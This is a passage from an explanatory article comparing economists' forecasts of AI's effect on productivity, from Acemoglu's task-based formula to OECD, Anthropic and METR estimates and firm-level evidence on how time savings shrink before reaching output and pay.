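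Acemoglu then added the revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X, which came to $460 billion, to spending on cyberattacks and cybersecurity. The total was about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI created new tasks on that scale and they did the same harm per dollar, GDP would rise by 2 percent while welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption (0.02 × 0.36). One passage in the published paper mistakenly gives this result as 0.072 percent.

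This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 2 percent is the size of existing industries, including Google's search advertising, much of which is not manipulative, as Acemoglu acknowledges. He also applies a ratio measured on social media to cybersecurity, where nobody has measured it. He does not estimate the good new tasks to set against the bad ones.

### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu's figures have hardly changed. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports his estimates that TFP will rise by about 0.55 percent over the next decade, that about 5 percent of tasks can be profitably automated, and that GDP will rise by 1 or 1.5 percent. Acemoglu told him that large gains from automation are possible but "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed", partly because the cost of integrating AI can use up the savings. MIT Stone Center's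 *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (updated November 2026) has a calculator that still lists his original inputs and lets readers change them.

The 5 percent in the July essay is the largest share of work that Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace completely within ten years. It is a narrower measure than the 4.6 percent in his paper, which also covered tasks where AI only helps. Someone could accept his estimate for complete replacement and still expect a much larger productivity gain if AI speeds up a large part of the remaining work.

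In the essay, Acemoglu argues that progress will be slow because a working technology can take a long time to become a useful product. According to Huxiu, the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already got 95 percent of words right in 1997, but takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems meant that consumers hardly benefited for the next two decades. ChatGPT spread far faster, and Acemoglu's paper cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. But his forecast depends on adoption by firms, and many people can use a chatbot long before firms have reorganized their work around it.

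Acemoglu's forecast is low partly because of how he thinks companies are choosing to develop AI. MIT quotes him as saying that they use it too much for automation and too little to give workers expertise and information. He, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for AI that makes human skills more valuable in a February 2026 paper. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) discusses that paper. He would expect larger productivity gains from AI that gave workers new things to do.

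By October 2026, Acemoglu's doubts extended to the reliability of the most advanced models. He granted that they have "impressive capabilities", but argued that the way labs train them may produce a "distorted intelligence" that malfunctions more often as people demand more of it, and he wanted to confine AI to safe uses. The economist Joshua Gans answered him point by point, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects both sides. Gans thinks a model can be both distorted and extremely capable, and that people can learn to manage its faults as they manage those of other people. He also objects that confining AI would prevent firms and users from experimenting to discover what it is good for. The effect on productivity depends heavily on how much it costs firms to catch the mistakes.

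## How do other economists get ten times as much from similar formulas?

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs. They assume that AI can do or speed up 60 percent of tasks, that using it will pay in half of these, and that it will save 40 percent of the labour cost. Labour makes up 57 percent of the value of the work, so the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

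That is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points (pp) a year. AI saves $6.84 of every $100 of output, compared with 66 cents in Acemoglu's calculation.

No single input explains the difference. All four are higher than Acemoglu's, and the formula multiplies them. MIT Stone Center puts the two sets side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
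| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap, profitability for 33 percent, the saving for 17 percent and the labour share for 3 percent. The difference in labour share does not reflect a real disagreement, since Aghion and Bunel took their figure from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper.

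Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each input: 18.5 to 68 percent for exposure, 23 to 80 percent for profitability and 27 to 40 percent for the saving. The gain is 0.07 pp a year, the same as Acemoglu's, when every input is at its lowest and 1.24 pp when every input is at its highest. They call 0.68 pp their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs, and they do not say how likely the other values are.

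### The evidence for the higher inputs

The exposure figure matters most and has the weakest support. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that work requires rather than at individual tasks. A lawyer's job depends heavily on reading and reasoning, which AI is good at, so a measure based on abilities can count the whole job as exposed even though AI cannot appear in court. Aghion and Bunel also cite two studies that rated tasks and found lower exposure, 18.5 and 19.9 percent, but they do not explain why they prefer the higher figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues.

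A broad measure of exposure also makes a high average saving less likely. The 40 percent saving comes from experiments on writing, programming and customer service chats, which all suit AI well. If 60 percent of work counts as exposed, that work must include many tasks where AI helps only a little, but Aghion and Bunel apply the 40 percent saving to all of it.

Their case is better on profitability. The computer vision study behind Acemoglu's 23 percent also projects how that share would grow as costs fall. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn (2022) that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. At that rate, AI would be profitable in about half of the tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, it would be profitable in about 80 percent. Acemoglu's objection about the cost of programming and data also applies to the estimate of half, but it has less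 force for language models. For these models, half is probably closer to the true share than 23 percent, although both figures come from a study of computer vision.

To estimate the saving, Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. Acemoglu used the 14 percent gain from the customer service study, but Aghion and Bunel point out that the gain settled at about 25 percent after three months, as staff got used to the tool. Using the later months makes sense for a ten-year forecast. The average of the three gains, 55.8, 40 and 25 percent, is about 40 percent.

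Using their figures for profitability and savings but keeping exposure at 20 percent gives a gain of 2.3 percent over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. This is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of theirs.

The formula gives only a total gain, so the number of years it takes is also an assumption. Cunningham lists Acemoglu's exposure, profitability and savings figures among the inputs of a study of Europe by Misch and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund. Misch and colleagues expect a gain of about 1 percent over five years, or 0.2 pp a year. Over ten years, the same total would be 0.1 pp a year.

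### The OECD's estimates by industry

Acemoglu's formula treats the economy as a single pool of tasks. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief first estimate the gain in each industry and then combine the industries in a model. For each industry, they multiply three figures:

productivity gain = gain on an exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

The gain on an exposed task is 30 percent in every industry, but the share of tasks exposed varies widely. According to *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, AI can substantially speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range is for the language models of 2023, and the high end adds software built on top of them. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent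 for the whole economy is therefore within the range that the OECD's economists find for the most exposed industries, which make up about a quarter of the US economy.

The 2024 study assumes that 23 percent of firms use AI after ten years in its low scenario and 40 percent in its high scenario. It bases these rates on how fast electricity, computers and the internet spread. In an industry with 80 percent exposure and 40 percent adoption, productivity rises by 9.6 percent over the decade. With 10 percent exposure and 23 percent adoption, it rises by 0.7 percent.

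The OECD's economists leave the labour share out of their formula. They argue that someone who finishes a task faster also frees the computer and the office space, so they count the full 30 percent as a gain in TFP. Acemoglu counts only the saved wages, which nearly halves the gain. The OECD's choice seems right for a growing firm that can put more work through the same office, but not for a firm that keeps a half-empty office, because it still pays the same rent.

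It is also difficult to work out from adoption rates how many tasks will be done with AI. The G7 study counts firms that use AI in their core business and assumes that they use it for every exposed task. Many firms will use it for only some of them, which would make the gain smaller.

The 30 percent figure is cautious. In their *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven studies with an average gain of 37 percent, or 31 percent without the programming studies. They also note that earlier forecasters mixed two measures. The customer service study measured extra output per hour, while the writing study measured time saved. Someone who needs 40 percent less time can produce 67 percent more per hour (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). When all seven results are converted to extra output per hour, the average gain is 57 percent, or 41 percent without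 the programming studies.

Links between industries add to the total productivity gain, since cheaper accounting also lowers costs for the carmakers and hospitals that buy it. The OECD model counts these savings using data on what each industry buys from the others, while Acemoglu's calculation has no multiplier for them.

### The Baumol effect

A productivity gain concentrated in a few industries can add less to overall growth as those industries shrink relative to the rest of the economy. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. If AI makes audits cheaper but not nursing, people will buy somewhat more audits, but spending on audits will still fall relative to spending on nursing. Nursing, where productivity grows slowly, then makes up a larger share of GDP, which slows average productivity growth.

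US computer manufacturing is an extreme case. Slides for *Miracle or Myth?* show that the industry's TFP rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, while its share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

The drag gets worse if workers cannot move from auditing to nursing. Suppose AI doubles auditors' productivity relative to nurses', and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two services is 0.5. If workers can move freely, the price of audits relative to nursing falls by half and people buy 41 percent more audits relative to nursing, so relative spending on audits falls by 29 percent. If nobody can move, there are twice as many audits relative to nursing, and their relative price has to fall to a quarter of its original level before clients will buy them all. Relative spending on audits then falls by 50 percent. The drag is smaller when workers can move because some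 of the time AI saves in auditing goes to nursing care, which people value more than additional audits.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, find that the Baumol effect stays small if σ between industries is high enough or if workers and capital can move freely. It matters more if demand is rigid and neither can move. The 2024 study also has a scenario in which AI works together with robots and so helps with manual work. The gains are larger in that scenario, even with rigid demand and no movement between industries, because they are spread more evenly.

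### What the OECD studies found

The 2024 ranges, 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 pp for labour productivity, are for the United States. The paper projected somewhat smaller gains in other countries, based on the assumption that firms there would adopt AI more slowly.

The 2025 study of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The low figures assume that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and the high figures assume that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Under these assumptions, about 30 to 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. Italy and Japan also gain less because finance,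 software and similar services make up only around 15 percent of their economies.

In the 2026 paper, which covers 65 US industries, AI adds as much as 0.9 pp a year to TFP. The conference version, in the programme for the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 pp. The 2024 figure of 0.9 pp was for labour productivity, not TFP. Multiplying the 2026 maximum by 1.5 gives the equivalent in labour productivity, about 1.35 pp, which is close to the top of the G7 range.

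Another OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), adds international trade and measures real income per person. In its central scenario, AI raises the growth of that income by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year across OECD and G20 countries. A country that is slow to adopt AI can still gain by importing services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The forecasts so far base their estimates of AI's savings on experiments with a few kinds of task. In November 2025, Anthropic instead used 100,000 conversations between people and its AI model, Claude. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of that time. Claude estimated that AI cut the time for work on a school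 curriculum from 4.5 hours to 11 minutes, but made checking diagnostic images only 20 percent faster.

The researchers matched these tasks to the O*NET database and weighted them by working time and wages. They added up the gains in logarithms, counting tasks that did not appear in the conversations as zero gain. If the whole economy used AI for the observed tasks within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and TFP by about 1.1. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain.

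This estimate is roughly 15 times the figure of about 0.12 pp a year that Acemoglu's inputs imply for labour productivity. Most of the gap comes from larger savings. An 80 percent cut in time is 1.61 in logarithms, six times Acemoglu's 0.27. The rest comes from AI affecting more work. A total gain of 18 percent implies that the observed tasks fill about 11 percent of paid working time, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) puts the share in Anthropic's data at 18 to 20 percent, but the formula would give more than 4 pp a year with that share and a tenfold speed-up.

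To test Claude's estimates, Anthropic compared them with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times, which would be 1 if Claude had put the tasks in the right order, was 0.44. Developers who knew the projects did only slightly better, at 0.50. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test supports Claude's ranking of software tasks by length, but the forecast depends on how much time AI saves in every kind of work, and nobody has checked that against real records.

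Other weaknesses make the estimate too high. People choose tasks that suit Claude, and the conversations don't show the time they later spend checking and correcting its work. Experiments have generally found smaller time savings. However, the calculation also assumes that AI will not improve for ten years, which pushes the estimate down. Anthropic presents the result as an exercise, not a forecast, and says that it leaves out how quickly firms will adopt AI.

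### The correction for unreliable output

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a similar number of requests sent to Claude by businesses' software. This time it multiplied the savings on each task by Claude's success rate, which was roughly two thirds for conversations. The estimated gain fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations and 1.0 for business software.

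This correction may still be too small, because it leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, but one attempt in three fails and the worker has to start again alone. The average time is then 32 minutes (12 plus a third of 60). If every task were like this, the gain would fall from 1.8 pp a year to about 0.7, rather than to 1.2. Workers who spot a failure early, or can use part of the result, would lose less time.

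The researchers also allowed for tasks that limit the rest of a job. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same time in the classroom. With σ = 0.5 between the tasks in each occupation, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 pp, or 0.6 to 0.8 pp after the correction for failures. If workers could easily replace slow tasks with fast ones (σ = 1.5), the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 pp before that correction.

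The larger sample contained many rare tasks, and according to a footnote, the researchers included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 pp. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 pp. The match between the two samples is therefore not independent support for the first result.

### What if models keep improving?

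In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to measure how much workers gain from better models. He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Tasks averaged about 26 minutes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals gave it a high grade.

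With AI, participants earned 81 percent more base pay per minute because they finished faster, and their grades also improved. Task time fell by about 8 percent for each year of progress between models. The improvement was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing. For multi-step tasks that used other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, it was 4.8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. But participants could only use a text chatbot, so the experiment does not show what AI agents that operate software themselves can do.

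People using AI earned an average grade of about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they had, even though the best models scored above 6 on their own. People with the strongest models often made the answer worse by editing it.

Merali then extended the 8 percent trend into the future. After five years, a person with AI would produce 2.75 times as much per hour as someone without it, a gain of 175 percent. He took this midpoint as the average for the decade and put it into Acemoglu's formula:

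0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

This gives productivity growth of about 20 percent over ten years. Merali assumes that using AI saves money in every exposed task, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage.

The calculation also treats 175 percent as a cost saving, but no saving can exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same output. With that saving, the exact formula for large changes gives a gain of about 10 percent at σ = 0.5. But output after ten years depends on the models people have by then, not those of year five, and with year-ten models the gain is about 13 percent. If AI is profitable in only half of the exposed tasks, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the gain falls to about 6 percent. This is close to their 6.8 percent, although this calculation combines much lower exposure with much larger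 savings.

### Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Penn Wharton

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs added up the time AI would save on the quarter of work it could take over, without modelling how industries affect one another. They estimated that labour productivity would rise by roughly 15 percent over the ten years after widespread adoption. Past productivity booms began about 20 years after a technology's breakthrough, when around half of businesses used it. The bank later estimated when the gains would arrive, forecasting a boost of 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

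The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. The result depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and whether workers spend the saved time on other useful work. Some comparisons cite a McKinsey figure of more than 3 percentage points, which also includes other automation technologies.

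The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects much less. Its paper *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once adoption is complete, growth falls back to less than 0.04 percentage points above its old rate, and this small permanent increase comes from shifts between industries.

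The group counts 40 percent of GDP as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure. As Cunningham explains, it uses the same 23 percent as Acemoglu for the share of that work where AI is profitable, which leaves about 10 percent of GDP. In its projection, 40 to 50 percent of workers use AI by the end of the first decade, and the saving grows from about 25 percent to 40 percent over the following decades. Multiplying 10 percent by 45 percent adoption and a 30 percent saving gives about 1.4 percent, close to the published figure for 2035. Like Acemoglu, the group leaves out new products and improvements in quality.

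The table lists the estimates with the assumption that matters most in each.

| Estimate | Measure | Result | Horizon | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 pp a year | Ten years | AI pays in 23% of exposed tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 pp a year (range 0.07 to 1.24) | Ten years | 60% of tasks are exposed |
| *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), US | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year | Ten years | 23 to 40% of firms use AI |
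| Same study | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 0.9 pp a year | Ten years | As above, and capital grows too |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year in the US and Britain, 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan | Ten years | AI spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2026), US | TFP | Up to 0.9 pp a year | Ten years | The Baumol effect stays small |
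| *AI meets trade* (2026) | Real income per person | 0.1 to 0.95 pp a year | Ten years | Speed of adoption in each country |
| Anthropic (2025) | Labour productivity | 1.8 pp a year | Ten years | Claude's time estimates are right and everyone adopts AI |
| Anthropic (2026) | Labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 pp a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 with σ = 0.5 | Ten years | Failed attempts cost no extra time |
| Merali | TFP, by Acemoglu's formula | About 20% in total | Ten years | AI pays in every exposed task and keeps improving |
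| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity | Just under 1.5 pp a year | Ten years after widespread adoption | Workers use the saved time productively |
| McKinsey (2023) | Labour productivity | 0.1 to 0.6 pp a year | To 2040 | Speed of adoption and use of the saved time |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Productivity and GDP | 1.5% in total | To 2035 | AI pays in 23% of exposed tasks |

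## What do studies of workers and firms show about the savings from AI?

Acemoglu took his figures for the labour that AI saves from a few experiments, all of which tested tools from early 2023 or earlier, and Aghion and Bunel used the same experiments. Researchers have since tested newer tools. Some have also tracked the gains from single tasks through to finished products, company results and pay, and found that they get smaller at almost every step.

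### The first experiments

Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals online and gave them short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and they worked 40 percent faster than the others, which is the figure Acemoglu used.

Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for the rest.

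The third experiment took place in a real workplace. For *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer service agents at a large company that introduced an AI assistant, which followed each chat and suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. The average gain was 14 percent, but novices gained 34 percent, while the most experienced agents gained very little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

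Programming seems to be different. Daniotti and colleagues analysed more than 30 million contributions by roughly 160,000 programmers. Beginners used AI most, but experienced programmers got the productivity gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

These experiments are poor guides to today's tools. The Copilot of 2022 completed code while the programmer typed, and the customer service assistant only made suggestions. Current agents can plan a task, write the code, run it and fix the errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives METR's figures as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, after all three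 experiments, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later.

### Trials with newer tools

METR's first trial gave a very different result from the early experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list tasks they needed to do in their own projects, 246 in all. The researchers then randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript.

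The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little to their knowledge. But the gap between their estimates and the measured times is a reason to distrust any study that asks people how much time AI saves them.

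METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting jobs he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR considers a speedup likely but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

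*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports METR's view, since participants held back tasks of this kind.

Outside programming, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had people make advertisements for a think tank, either in pairs or with an AI agent. In the October 2026 version of the study, which had 2,234 participants, people with an agent made 50 percent more ads per person than people in pairs, so one person with an agent made about three quarters as many ads as a pair. The gain in output per worker is clear, but the task is again one that suits AI.

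### From more code to finished software

Software development is the best field for tracing how a gain from AI in the first task affects later stages, because programmers' work leaves records at every stage. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, then proposes adding changes to the main version of the program through a pull request, which colleagues normally review. A release is a version for users.

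*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everybody at once, perhaps because of better models, automated review, or reasons unrelated to AI. Other statistical methods give a smaller effect from starting to use AI, and one of those estimates could be due to chance.

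The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise either. But the setting was favourable, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. The gain from adopting AI was 44 percent in newer code but only 12 percent in code from before 2022, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects.

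Reviewers had trouble keeping up because the company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review replaced the missing human review. Nobody yet knows how much harm the reduced human attention will do, since the number of reverted changes is only a rough sign of quality and some defects take years to cause trouble.

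In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI through to software releases. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and of agents that write code while the programmer supervises.

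| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work on their own added another 34 percent to commits. The combined effect of all three generations of tools is roughly 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. Developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate the estimated gains. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23 percent after developers adopted it. Even if none of that rise was due to Docker itself, most of the rise with AI agents would remain.

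To explain the pattern, they used a CES function like the one in the task models. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, for example new code with the time to test it. If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which sets the exponents, and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage fit the autocomplete data best. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A is 3.28 and the formula predicts 54 percent more files, close to the 51 percent in the table. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9 percent more releases, compared with the actual 10 percent.

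With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9 percent. Autocomplete had therefore already provided almost all the gain possible from faster code writing alone. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, which suggests that they also help with later stages. However, the model has only two fitted values, and it assumes that developers do not spend the time they save on testing and review, which would allow more releases.

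More releases do not guarantee more users either. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable even with only a few users.

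Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. The estimated gain in output is much smaller than the increase in code because writing code is only part of research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

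### What reaches firms and pay

Denmark has unusually good data on jobs and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces there about AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed noticeably in any occupation, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1 percent.

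The average saving is far below the 14 to 56 percent in the early experiments, but the findings are compatible. If AI saves people 30 percent of the time they spend on certain tasks, and those tasks take up a tenth of their working time, it saves 3 percent of their working time overall.

We can infer little about productivity from the unchanged earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. At that rate, a saving of 3 percent would raise earnings by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, too little for the study to detect. The rest of the gains could go to the employer or customers, or give workers a lighter workload.

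A later version of the study, RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again found no effect on average pay or hours, but in workplaces that supported AI, one in five users had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to move to new occupations, often in IT support or clerical work. Earnings grew faster for workers who switched, but too few switched to affect the average.

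Executives report little effect from AI on productivity so far but expect more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. Eighty-nine percent said that AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer staff.

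This works out at just under 0.5 pp of labour productivity growth a year, or 0.75 pp for the American executives, who expected 2.25 percent. Both figures lie between Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.1 pp and Aghion and Bunel's 1.0 pp, after converting both forecasts to labour productivity. But the executives were describing existing firms, and many had little experience of AI. They used it an average of 1.5 hours a week.

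In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), nearly 750 American executives reported productivity gains from AI that varied by industry. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, also found that firms became more productive after investing in AI. They attribute the gains to staff's knowledge of how to run their own firm, which takes time to build up.

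McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) shows a similar gap between individuals and companies. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent reported any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, since competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Managers' predictions also deserve some caution. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026.

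### Where the savings go

People's choice of tasks explains part of the gap between faster work on individual tasks and gains in output. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven technical staff finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code, a coding agent, an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR considers their real productivity gain substantially lower.

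These tasks suited the agent. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour instead of ten. This does not save her nine hours, because she would not have spent ten hours on the chart. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The typical answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but this is also the workers' own estimate.

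Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Suppose a paralegal needs 60 minutes to review a lease. With AI, she spends six minutes giving instructions and 20 minutes checking the answer, which saves her 57 percent of the time. Without the check, she would save 90 percent. AI agents do not remove the need for checking. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer service workers supervised an agent's chats while still handling other customers themselves.

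Work can also pile up at the next step, as it did for reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. A law firm has the same problem if its paralegals produce twice as many reports for the same partner to sign.

Workers may not use the time they save to do more work. An employee who finishes a report an hour early might take a longer lunch, particularly if her pay doesn't depend on how she uses the hour. She is better off, but her employer pays for the same hours and gets the same output, so measured productivity does not change.

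Sometimes there is also no demand for more output. If a law firm's clients sign the same number of leases as before, reviewing them faster won't bring in more business unless lower prices attract new clients. The firm can cut paid hours instead, but this raises the economy's output only if the people it no longer needs find other work, as the task models assume.

### Which losses should fade

More reliable models need less checking, and AI can do some of the checking itself. But people will probably keep checking where mistakes are expensive or the law holds someone responsible, even if the model is usually right. The problem of selected tasks should also shrink as AI becomes useful for more kinds of work, but it will get harder to find people willing to work without AI for an experiment.

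Better tools can lengthen delays at the next step before they shorten them, because they produce more work for people to approve. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take over later stages. The gain in releases doubled as tools progressed from autocomplete to agents, which supports their view. But even with better models, firms must also change who approves what.

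The remaining two losses depend much less on the technology. Employees and their managers decide whether the saved time goes into work. Demand can grow as prices fall, but not for everything. For example, people have limited time to try new apps.

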